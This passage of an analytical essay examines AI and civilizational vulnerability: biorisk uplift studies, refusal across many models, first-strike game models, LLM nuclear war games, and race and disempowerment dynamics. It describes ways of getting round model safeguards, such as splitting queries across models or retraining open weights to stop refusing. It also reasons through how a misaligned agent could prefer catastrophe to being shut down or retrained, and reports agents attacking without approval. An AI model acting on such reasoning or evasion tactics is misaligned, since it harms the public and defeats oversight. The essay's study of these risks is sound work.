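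AI already helps novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with access to several models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone. This suggests that novices sometimes make the results worse, and that an agent doing all of the computer work might be more dangerous than a novice asking a chatbot for help. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that coding agents can operate specialized biological design tools, which lets novices use them and lets experts test far more designs.

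The physical bottleneck is therefore probably real but may not last. It would weaken if models gave better advice, or if an agent could send instructions to automated laboratory equipment. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people behind the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such experiments overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect, and recommends running them every six months.

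### The weakest gatekeeper

Developers have become less confident that their models are safe in the hands of beginners. Anthropic found no benefit in a 2024 experiment on basic laboratory procedures, according to the Brazilian news report *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026). In a more recent test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models without the usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic then added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training.

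AI may also help experts. In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on writing protocols for catastrophic biological scenarios. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but even the best protocols were not fully workable.

Anthropic also said in September 2026 that it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Some of the requests apparently came from state laboratories, according to Enikos, a Greek news site that summarized a *New York Times* analysis. If so, those scientists were unlike the lone nihilists of Bostrom's Type-1 cases, and they may have had other ways to get expert help. The same analysis quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk but that this could change as models built for biology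 improve.

A developer can block such requests, but a user whom most models refuse needs only one that complies. Suppose someone asks 30 capable models for help and each has a 95 percent chance of refusing. If the refusals are independent, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one model will comply. If one of the 30 always complies, the user will get help however strict the other 29 are. The average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to safety, because access depends on the most permissive model that is capable enough to help.

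Correlated behavior helps here, because a user gains less by trying several models if they tend to refuse the same requests. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants, who could switch between models, reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse despite the safeguards. They were answering test questions, which a filter is more likely to let through than an open request for a weapon. A careful plotter, however, would also make his questions look like ordinary biology, and he might divide them among several models so that no developer could see the whole project.

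The most permissive model will often be an open-weight one, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Nielsen cites research in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. Models built for biology have the same weakness. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and the model is very bad at generating human viruses. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks it nearly certain that someone could quickly undo this precaution with further training. GovAI warns that AI agents could help more people do so, so a permissive agent could help its user get past another model's safeguards.

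Open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed models. This lag gives defenders time between the first closed model that can help with a dangerous task and the first open one that can. The protection is temporary because a known pathogen does not become harder to make as AI improves, so open models will eventually be able to help make it if they keep improving. The lag is useful only if someone notices when closed models reach the dangerous level. A developer can add a filter to a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

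### Why so few people have tried

Very few people have ever attempted mass killing on anything like this scale, so the share of people willing to try it must be tiny. Nearly everyone could start a deadly fire, for example, but hardly anyone does so on purpose. Still, among eight billion people, even a tiny share could be too many if a single success were enough to devastate civilization.

Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and its top leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in the cult's possession to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

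The number of past attempts at mass destruction is a poor measure of how many people are willing to cause it, because people seldom attempt what they believe is impossible. Suppose one group makes a serious attempt every 15 years, with a 5 percent chance of success. An attempt would then succeed about once every 300 years. If AI agents made attempts ten times as frequent and ten times as likely to succeed, one would succeed about every three years.

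Multiplying the four factors together also hides the fortunate fact that the people who most want to end the world are often the least able to do it. Nielsen observes that they often suffer from serious mental illness and are not especially competent, with Aum a partial exception. Agents that used their skill to help anyone who asked would weaken this protection. They could raise the success rate most among people with the worst intentions, while barely changing what an average user could do.

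Forecasters expect a more modest effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Before learning the results of the laboratory trial, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards, the median fell to 0.2 percent. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would be 0.7 percent, a little more than double the original.

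These estimates suggest that the forecasters see laboratory skill as one barrier among several. The estimates also cover accidental leaks, which AI help for terrorists would not affect. The outbreak in the question could be thousands of times smaller than Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the forecasts do not suggest that a Type-1 vulnerability exists now. However, the same forecasters had greatly overestimated how well AI would work in the trial. The median forecaster predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and virologists' predictions were less accurate than superforecasters'. Experts may therefore overestimate or underestimate this risk.

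### Why an AI agent might want destruction

So far, the destructive motive has come from a person. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained the materials or released a pathogen. The greater concern, according to the article, is that agents with broad research goals and weak oversight might take dangerous steps that nobody asked for.

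AI systems also have a practical reason for restraint. They run on chips that need electricity, cooling and repair, all of which people provide. An agent that killed most of humanity would probably stop running soon afterwards and fail at any goal that required it to keep running. A suicidal human attacker may feel that the destruction is worth dying for, but destroying its own power supply would be self-defeating for an agent that sees destruction only as a means to something else.

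This restraint would weaken as robots became able to run power stations, mines and chip factories, because an agent would then need people much less. A pathogen might suit it better than a nuclear bomb, because disease leaves machines intact. Such an agent could kill people without hating them. Nielsen compares this possibility to the way humans have wiped out many species, often because it was convenient.

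An agent that expected people to stop it might cause a catastrophe before it could survive without them. Suppose an agent estimates that it has a 10 percent chance of reaching its goal while people are in charge, because they will probably shut it down or retrain it. It estimates that a catastrophe would raise the chance to only 20 percent, because its few robots would probably fail to keep the power on. If it cares only about the goal, it will prefer the catastrophe, even though it depends heavily on people.

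Other agents might never have had this restraint. An agent whose goal ends with its current task loses nothing if the power fails next month, and one that misjudges how much it depends on people may attack anyway. Devastation as Bostrom defines it could leave up to 85 percent of humanity alive, which might be enough to keep some data centers running. An obedient agent acting for a suicidal principal has no reason to consider its own survival unless the principal tells it to.

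AI currently depends almost completely on people, so a capable agent with long-term goals has a strong reason not to attack them. The more immediate danger is therefore that people will use AI's skills to cause mass destruction. Attacks by agents themselves could become the more immediate danger if agents gained control of enough robots and infrastructure.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Nielsen argues that obedient AI does not remove the danger if "recipes for ruin" exist. He defines these as technologies that are cheap and easy to make and deploy, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. They would be an extreme kind of black ball, since Bostrom's black balls can also be expensive and difficult to make.

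*ASI existential risk* starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature can always be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and computer chips, but also to nuclear weapons. People will want AI systems that discover as much as possible, because the benefits are immense. Any limit on what those systems reveal depends on social agreement, and armies, companies and open-source groups will disagree about where to set it. The techniques for building a restricted system also work for building an unrestricted one, so somebody will build an unrestricted system. If a recipe for ruin exists, that system can help someone find and use it.

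Nielsen adds that work on alignment may bring this situation closer. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT more polite, which helped it succeed as a product. That success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. He compares making AI safe to making matches safe. Societies control fire less by making matches safer than by using better building materials, fire codes and alarms.

One reply is that recipes for ruin may not exist. Many people feel that causing immense destruction can't be cheap and easy. Nielsen answers that a single person can start a fire for free and do millions or even billions of dollars of damage. This shows that a small effort can cause vastly disproportionate destruction, but burning down a town is still very far from ending humanity. He admits that neither side can prove its case, and that people's intuitions depend heavily on their professional background.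 In *Which Future?* he adds that the world's vulnerability changes with its technology and institutions.

Another reply is that aligned systems could decline to develop such recipes, as some human scientists have done. Several biologists were working towards "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. When they realized that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria, they published a warning and abandoned the work. An AI system with good judgment could do the same, but one that simply obeyed its user would develop the recipe if asked.

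Nielsen answers that other groups will build systems that do not refuse, unless a single organization comes to dominate. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes has objected that if one AI system ends up in control, its alignment matters most. Nielsen accepts that alignment is important but sees it as one part of the larger goal of making the world safe.

His answer is convincing for known recipes, because a weak model with no restrictions may be good enough to follow one. It is less convincing for undiscovered recipes, because inventing one might take the most capable AI systems in the world, which only a few developers may have. If all those developers trained their systems to decline, a recipe could stay undiscovered until less careful developers caught up. The delay might last only as long as open-weight models lag behind the leading ones, but it would give people time to prepare before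 the recipe existed. Refusing to invent a recipe therefore protects people more than refusing to explain a known one.

### Which populations are more dangerous

The risk rises with the number of separately controlled models that can do the job, because any one of them might fail to prevent misuse. It also rises with the number of principals who can use them, and with the share of a project that agents can complete without a skilled person. Open weights increase all three. A population of copies of a few closed models would have fewer separate points of failure, but a single flaw in one model's safeguards could open every copy of it to misuse.

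Agents could lower the risk by refusing to help and alerting someone, as a human accomplice does by going to the police. Copies of one model would do this less reliably than people. Four independent recruits who each had a 20 percent chance of reporting the plot would expose it 59 percent of the time, but four copies with the same chance would expose it only 20 percent of the time if they all reported or all stayed silent. A plotter would also choose the model least likely to report him, and he could train an open-weight model not to.

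Agents with lasting memory would be more useful to a person plotting mass destruction over a year, and could also pursue such a project for themselves. But they would have more reason than agents that last only a short session to care whether people were still there to keep the power on.

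## When striking first pays

A Type-1 catastrophe needs somebody willing to destroy civilization, but in a Type-2a vulnerability, wanting to survive can be enough reason to launch a devastating attack. Bostrom points out that a handful of nuclear arsenals would be less alarming if only one in a million of the actors able to launch an attack would choose to do so. The danger comes when attacking would secure something almost any government wants, such as safety from an enemy who may be about to attack.

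This danger remains even if AI agents are perfectly obedient. Suppose a president asks an agent whether to launch a nuclear attack, and attacking first would give the country its best chance of survival. An honest, obedient agent will say so, and will launch the attack if the president orders it.

### How second-strike forces make waiting safer

By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had fairly secure second-strike forces, which would survive an attack and retaliate. Bostrom notes that before then, American war plans leaned much more towards attacking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis.

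Missile submarines were especially useful because an attacker was unlikely to find them all. The alternatives had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and made accidents and unauthorized attacks more likely. Hardened silos could protect missiles on land, but a country with enough missiles in silos might be able to destroy its enemy's forces in a first strike. Missiles on road vehicles are harder to hit, but the Soviet Union did not deploy them until 1985.

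In "safe first strike", none of these protections works. Bostrom imagines that submarines can be tracked, launches can't be detected, and nuclear weapons are so fragile that one explosion destroys others over a wide area. Each side then has a reason to attack simply because the other side also has a reason to.

The real Cold War may have come closer to this than most people realized. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Bostrom also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals.

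### A model of the first strike

Suppose an actor receives a payoff of P if peace lasts, F if it strikes first, and S if a rival strikes first. Let s be the chance that some rival will strike if the actor waits. Waiting is then worth (1 − s)P + sS on average, and striking is worth F. The actor does better by striking when

s > (P − F)/(P − S).

With P = 100, F = 80 and S = 0, the threshold is 20 percent. This actor prefers peace to victory and would strike only out of fear. It waits if it has one rival with a 5 percent chance of striking. It also waits if it has four such rivals acting independently, because the chance that at least one strikes is 18.5 percent. With a fifth, the chance rises to 22.6 percent and the actor strikes, even though no rival has become more hostile.

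Fear can also spread. Among five identical actors, each faces four rivals and waits, so there is a 77 percent chance that nobody strikes. If a sixth joins, each faces five rivals and all six decide to strike.

The model so far assumes that one strike disarms every rival. This is much harder with many rivals, and any survivor can retaliate. Let d be the chance of disarming each rival, independently of the others, and suppose that retaliation is as bad as suffering a first strike. With n rivals, a strike is worth 80 × dⁿ on average instead of 80, which raises the threshold.

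| Number of rivals | Chance that a rival strikes | Threshold if d = 100% | Threshold if d = 99% | Threshold if d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 21% | 28% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 24% | 53% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 28% | 72% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 35% | 90% |

When d is 90 percent, the actor waits however many rivals it has, because each new rival cuts the chance of disarming everyone by a tenth but the chance of lasting peace by only a twentieth. When d is 99 percent, the actor waits with five rivals but strikes with ten. A large enough number of rivals makes striking worthwhile if and only if d is above 95 percent, the chance that each rival would have stayed peaceful anyway.

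This result depends on how much damage the survivors can do. If retaliation left the actor with a payoff of 60 instead of 0, it would strike ten rivals even when d was only 90 percent.

Whether striking first pays also depends on how independent the rivals are. If they all run the same software, one flaw might let the actor disarm all of them at once. The chance of disarming everyone would then stay at 90 percent however many rivals there were, and seven would be enough to make the actor strike. But rivals that run copies of one model might also all make the same decision about whether to attack. If they did, the chance that at least one attacks would stay at 5 percent, and the actor would wait.

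### Whether many obedient systems can coexist

In the extreme case described at the start, AI systems do what their users intend, and eventually one user tells his system to hide, grow stronger and take over. The argument for expecting this begins with the claim that the first very capable systems will probably follow instructions, because the people who run AI projects like power and because such systems may be easier to build than ones with good values of their own.

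The first project to succeed could try to stop all the others. But if progress is gradual, its AI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. That might fail or start a nuclear war, and the project's leaders might not dare to try. If the other projects weren't stopped, more and more people would control such systems. They would face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because whoever attacked first would probably win.

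In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. In the model above, this requires F to be greater than P. If F were 110 and P were 100, an actor would strike even if it were certain that no rival ever would. If F is only 80, the game is different, and peace can last as long as the players trust one another. Reassurance can therefore stop an owner who would attack out of fear, but not one who would rather rule the world than share it. As more people own such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them has that preference.

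The first project may be able to stop the others by attacking, but the attack could be so bloody that cautious leaders put it off until someone more ruthless has the chance. So it is consistent to claim both that the first attacker wins and that the first project may not stop the others.

A more serious objection is that attackers may not have such a large advantage. They may have one in biology without having one everywhere, and the evidence differs by domain. When there are many owners, an aggressor also faces many enemies who could unite against him. The model supports this objection when d is below 95 percent. The nuclear powers have so far avoided nuclear war with one another, but nine states are a small sample compared with thousands of companies or individuals.

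A capable AI could also warn its owner if an attack would probably ruin everyone. This would help prevent attacks based on miscalculation, but not attacks that the AI correctly predicts its owner would win.

In a milder version of the argument, a few governments with such systems could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless their systems found new ways to cooperate. The main hope is that leaders will recognize the danger once they can talk to an AI far more capable than themselves. They could then agree to stop further development and share the benefits widely enough for other countries to accept the agreement.

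### When one system can disable the rest

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether several power-seeking AI systems would coexist or one would disable the others. The systems they consider pursue their own goals, so they resemble misaligned agents more than obedient ones, but a state that orders its agent to attack a rival's system faces the same problem of when to strike.

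Their basic model has a leader that attacks and a laggard that defends. Let A be the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, D the time the laggard needs to build a defense, and L the time by which the laggard trails the leader. The leader succeeds if

A < L + D.

In one of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defense takes 3. With small random variations in these times, the leader has a 0.3 percent chance of success. When the lag averages 60 and an attack takes only 6, success is almost certain. The time each system takes to become capable cancels out because it is the same for both.

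The formula implies that speeding up attack and defense equally favors the leader, unless the lag shrinks as well. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 10 and the lag is 15. The laggard finishes its defense after 25 days and survives. If AI makes attack and defense both ten times faster but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 3 days and the laggard is not ready until day 16.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader that can attack to do so unless failure would harm it badly, because victory would let it pursue its goals without interference. They argue that a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defense would. This is doubtful when the laggard can retaliate. In the first-strike model, a leader with a 90 percent chance of disarming its only rival would prefer to wait if retaliation would destroy the leader.

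They also find that attacking becomes less attractive when there are more systems or when a system does not know whether it is the leader. An attacker must get ahead of every rival to end up alone, while a complete defense protects a system from all of them. They assume such a defense is possible. If defenses worked only some of the time, more rivals would also mean more chances for an attack to get through.

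Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several systems would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each has a 10 percent chance of having values aligned with ours, a single survivor will probably be hostile, while about a tenth of a large population would be aligned. But this holds only if the systems get their values independently. If a large population consisted of copies of three models, each with a 10 percent chance of alignment, the chance that none of the systems was aligned would be 73 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that a long war between AI systems could kill human bystanders.

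The systems in their model do not bargain, which is an important limitation. War harms both sides, so they should usually prefer a deal that gives each what it could expect to win by fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational actors sometimes fight anyway. They may have private information, such as their true strength, and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. The laggard gains little from concessions that only make the leader better able to attack later.

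### How language models behave in war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides predicted what the other would do, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

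In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear action, including threats, its opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini deliberately chose one, and GPT-5.2 carried out two by accident. Both times, GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser but still extreme option, which the simulation randomly replaced with the highest one. Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2's attacks as choices, but the main text makes clear that they were accidents.

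Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities. After a deadline, a rival can no longer punish an attack or reward restraint. If GPT-5.2 was responding to that, its behavior in long-running situations is weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis it expected to be the last. But each scenario either always had a deadline or never did, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

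The rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions also warned of terrible consequences for backing down. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the instructions told each leader that the enemy was about to attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the first-strike model, this means s was close to 100 percent and F was far above S, so striking was the reasonable choice. Yet Claude, facing Gemini in the same scenario, suggested at one point that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated.

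Payne responds to the worry that Cold War details in the instructions determined the results by noting that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, and that each played both sides. This shows that the models' own tendencies mattered, but the instructions may still have affected how often all three used nuclear weapons. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings. The models are older than today's leading ones, and no human players took part under the same rules.

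Earlier studies found similar tendencies in simpler settings. Payne cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. These results are a reason not to assume that an AI adviser will be cautious, but they do not measure how likely a current model is to recommend a real nuclear attack.

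Agents built from the same model can fight rather than cooperate when they have instructions to serve opposing states. Two copies of Claude did so in a game that one side won in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two pairs played different scenarios, so the difference may not be due to the models.

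### What AI changes

AI could make a first strike more or less tempting by changing how fast, how visible and how trustworthy the actors are. A very fast attack leaves people little time to check whether a warning is real. Governments might respond by letting AI agents decide when to retaliate. This would protect them against an attack that killed their leaders, but it would make a false alarm more dangerous.

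Hidden copies could make a first strike less tempting, much as submarines did. Software is easy to copy, so an attacker could rarely be sure of having destroyed every copy of a rival's agents. An AI system with backups also loses less if attacked. If S were 60 instead of 0, the threshold for striking in the original example would rise from 20 to 50 percent. But an attacker with backups also has less to fear from retaliation. Backups do not protect people in cities, so they matter more to a misaligned agent than to a government that values its citizens. And a backup can do little without working computers and power.

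An agent could also make threats more credible. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A promise of peace might likewise become more credible if an owner could build an agent that would never strike first, and prove that it wouldn't.

Reading the agent's code would not reliably prove how it will behave, because a language model's behavior depends on its instructions and on a vast number of parameters that nobody fully understands. Its owner could also replace it after the inspection, so inspectors would need to know which system was really in charge. This is part of the wider problem of verifying agreements.

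Reliable inspection can help rivals avoid war if they can make agreements and keep them, because knowing each other's strength helps them find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that uncertainty is safer when rivals can't make such agreements, because a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack. Inspection that revealed who was ahead without making agreements more reliable could therefore encourage the leader to strike.

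Agents that sometimes disobey create a further danger, because an unauthorized attack by a state's AI agent could look deliberate to the victim. In Payne's simulation, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. Even at 5 percent, ten such actions would have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's approval. If one nuclear power's agents attacked another nuclear power this way during a crisis, the victim might retaliate before it learned that the attack was unauthorized.

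The first-strike model also covers a misaligned agent that expects people to shut it down or retrain it. If it is certain they will, s is 100 percent, and the agent gains by striking whenever F is greater than S. Many misaligned agents could act as one side in a conflict if they coordinated. Otherwise, each would also have to consider whether the others would attack it or expose its plans.

### The race to deploy unsafe AI

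A developer can face the same pressure without wanting to attack anyone. Bostrom suggests, for example, that the race to build superintelligence could be a real-world Type-2a vulnerability. The devastating act is launching an unsafe system, and the harm is the risk it imposes on everyone.

He illustrates this structure with a variation on the Manhattan Project. Suppose physicists had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to find out for certain. Almost everyone would have wanted to wait. But the project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, because they feared that a 1 percent risk would not deter Hitler and that he would get a nuclear monopoly. If the world had ended, the two sides' inability to coordinate would have been part of the cause. In a pure Type-0 accident, by contrast, the actors would go ahead even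 if they could coordinate.

A conscientious AI developer could reach the same decision. Suppose the leading developer thinks its system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now, and that another year of work would reduce this to 1 percent. It also thinks a less careful rival has a 50 percent chance of launching first during that year, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If the risk depends only on the first system launched, waiting carries a 15.5 percent risk. The developer therefore launches now to make the world safer, although the risk would be only 1 percent if everyone waited.

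More rivals make the problem worse. If each of five rivals has a 13 percent chance of launching first, the chance that at least one does is the same 50 percent. The threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but nothing similar discourages the developer unless governments create it.

Each developer may also think it is more careful than its rivals. If two developers both put the risk of their own launch at 10 percent and the other's at 30 percent, each may hurry to launch first. If the true risk is 30 percent for both, the world gets the dangerous launch that each was trying to prevent. Obedient agents would not solve this problem, and they could make each developer more afraid of falling behind because they would speed up everyone's research. An agent could give its developer a more accurate estimate of the risk, but the developer would still have to worry about what its rivals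 would do.

### Deterring the race with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state races to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, none has much to gain from making one.

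The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A state with secure submarines can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, because a superintelligent system might be able to block it afterwards. The proposal therefore relies on a kind of first strike, and it works only if states can recognize the right moment. That could be harder than detecting a missile launch, because a dangerous advance in AI might be a better algorithm that nobody outside the laboratory can see.

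The threat of sabotage could also fail because of timing. Suppose a project's system can defend itself 40 days after the first visible sign of a breakthrough, but a rival needs 60 days to prepare its sabotage. The rival would have to start preparing before that sign appeared and act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack a harmless project. Even successful sabotage might delay the developer only briefly if it had hidden backups of its model and could rent computers elsewhere.

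The threat could also change how states build AI. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to bury its data centers, spread its systems across many sites and hide its progress, which would make it harder for rivals to tell when to act. It might also attack the saboteurs first. If it had nuclear weapons, it could treat an attack on its data centers as an act of war, and a rival might not carry out its threat for fear of nuclear war.

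Sabotage is most plausible as a deterrent when a project depends on a few large, visible data centers and a cyberattack can disrupt it without killing anyone. Under those conditions, a state could slow its rival with less risk of escalation. The threat would weaken if capable models could be trained on smaller or more scattered hardware. It would also do little against a project already far enough ahead to protect itself.

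## Harms that no one intends

In a Type-2b vulnerability, small harms by many actors can add up to devastate civilization. No single actor has the power to cause that outcome, and nobody needs to want it, whereas a first strike happens only if somebody decides to launch it.

Global warming could have been a worse problem without people being any greedier than they are now. In Bostrom's example, "worse global warming", the climate could have been more sensitive to greenhouse gases. Fossil fuels could have been cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy more expensive. Greenhouse gases could have built up for decades with little visible harm before temperatures suddenly shot up. Bostrom adds that devastation might also require geoengineering, such as deliberately cooling the planet, to fail.

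### A saving of less than 1 percent

Bostrom illustrates the incentive with a thought experiment in which almost everyone in the world can do something that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, but if half the population does it, civilization is devastated. If X is zero, few people will bother. As X rises, more people do it, and he thinks a value below 1 percent may be enough to tempt half of them.

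Such a small sum could be enough because one person's restraint is very unlikely to change the outcome. Among eight billion people, a single choice matters only if everyone else splits almost exactly in half. Even someone who dreads the devastation can therefore reason that his choice won't affect whether it happens, so he may as well take the money.

Making people more altruistic would help only a little. If a worldwide change of heart doubled the saving needed to tempt people to use a harmful technology from 1 to 2 percent, it would prevent devastation only from technologies that saved them between 1 and 2 percent. Those that saved more would still be disastrous.

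### What delegation changes

If each person faces this choice once, and AI agents make 60 percent of the choices on people's behalf and take the saving 90 percent of the time, then 54 percent of all choices are harmful. That is enough to devastate civilization, even if everyone who decides without an agent refuses the saving.

The agents in this example may be perfectly obedient, since their principals asked them to cut costs and they did. A customer who would have been ashamed to take the saving might never learn that his agent took it for him. Agents also remove the inconvenience that now stops many people from doing profitable but harmful things. Someone might pass up $100 a year if arranging it took an afternoon, but an agent could arrange it in seconds. Delegation could therefore lower the value of X at which half the population causes harm.

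If a few models make most of the delegated choices, one developer can shift a large share of those choices at once. Suppose two developers each supply half of the agents, and all the agents take the saving 80 percent of the time. The harmful share is then 48 percent, just below the threshold. If one developer releases an update that raises its agents' rate to 90 percent, the harmful share rises to 51 percent. In tests on individual tasks, the update would probably look like an improvement, because customers would save more money.

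A developer could also prevent the disaster this way. If both developers' agents took the saving 90 percent of the time and one developer cut its agents' rate to 10 percent, the harmful share would fall from 54 to 30 percent. Some customers might then switch to the other developer to get the saving back, but five-sixths of the first developer's customers would have to switch before the harmful share returned to 50 percent. No campaign to persuade billions of people could work as quickly. But the developer would lose business by showing restraint, so it faces a version of the same temptation as everyone else.

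### A web of companies that no longer needs people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that competition could cause human extinction without any single culprit. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells the story of a "Production Web".

Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and it soon does most of the work of managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they no longer need anything from companies outside the group. They stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they used to trace transactions. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them,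 they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch describes several versions of the scenario, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and the others do the same. He calls what happens a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, it makes little difference who walks in front, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

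In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going, so shutting down or realigning one company may achieve little. Critch recommends both reducing that pressure and giving AI systems a strong preference against pushing people aside.

One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would not let them suffocate. It would warn them and spend some of its wealth on securing food, water and air. The companies in the story got their objectives from training on productive business practices, and nobody fully understands those objectives. This sounds like ordinary misalignment, and making each system more faithful to its owners might be enough to prevent it.

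AI systems can be more or less faithful to their owners' wishes, and owners may accept a less faithful system if it works faster. For example, an AI chief executive might pause every week to check its plans with the board. If a rival company drops these meetings and starts to win contracts, the board might tell its own AI to stop checking in, although every board would prefer that they all kept the meetings. The directors might do this even if the AI warns them that its decisions will drift away from what they want.

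How far this would go depends on how much human control costs. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of returns its owner reinvests. Most owners reinvest 99 percent, while one spends more on people and reinvests 95 percent. By the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000 times, hers has grown about 6,900 times, which is less than a third behind, so she can afford to look after people. But if keeping people in charge of decisions halved her growth rate, her wealth would have grown only 100 times, and she would be practically irrelevant. Competition may therefore leave plenty of money for human welfare while making it very expensive for people to supervise how that money is earned.

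### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument to culture and government. They claim that large social systems serve people fairly well partly because those systems cannot run without people. Consumers do about 70 percent of the spending in the US economy, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor. A café needs customers with money, and the customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work instead, people would lose those wages and businesses would lose their spending.

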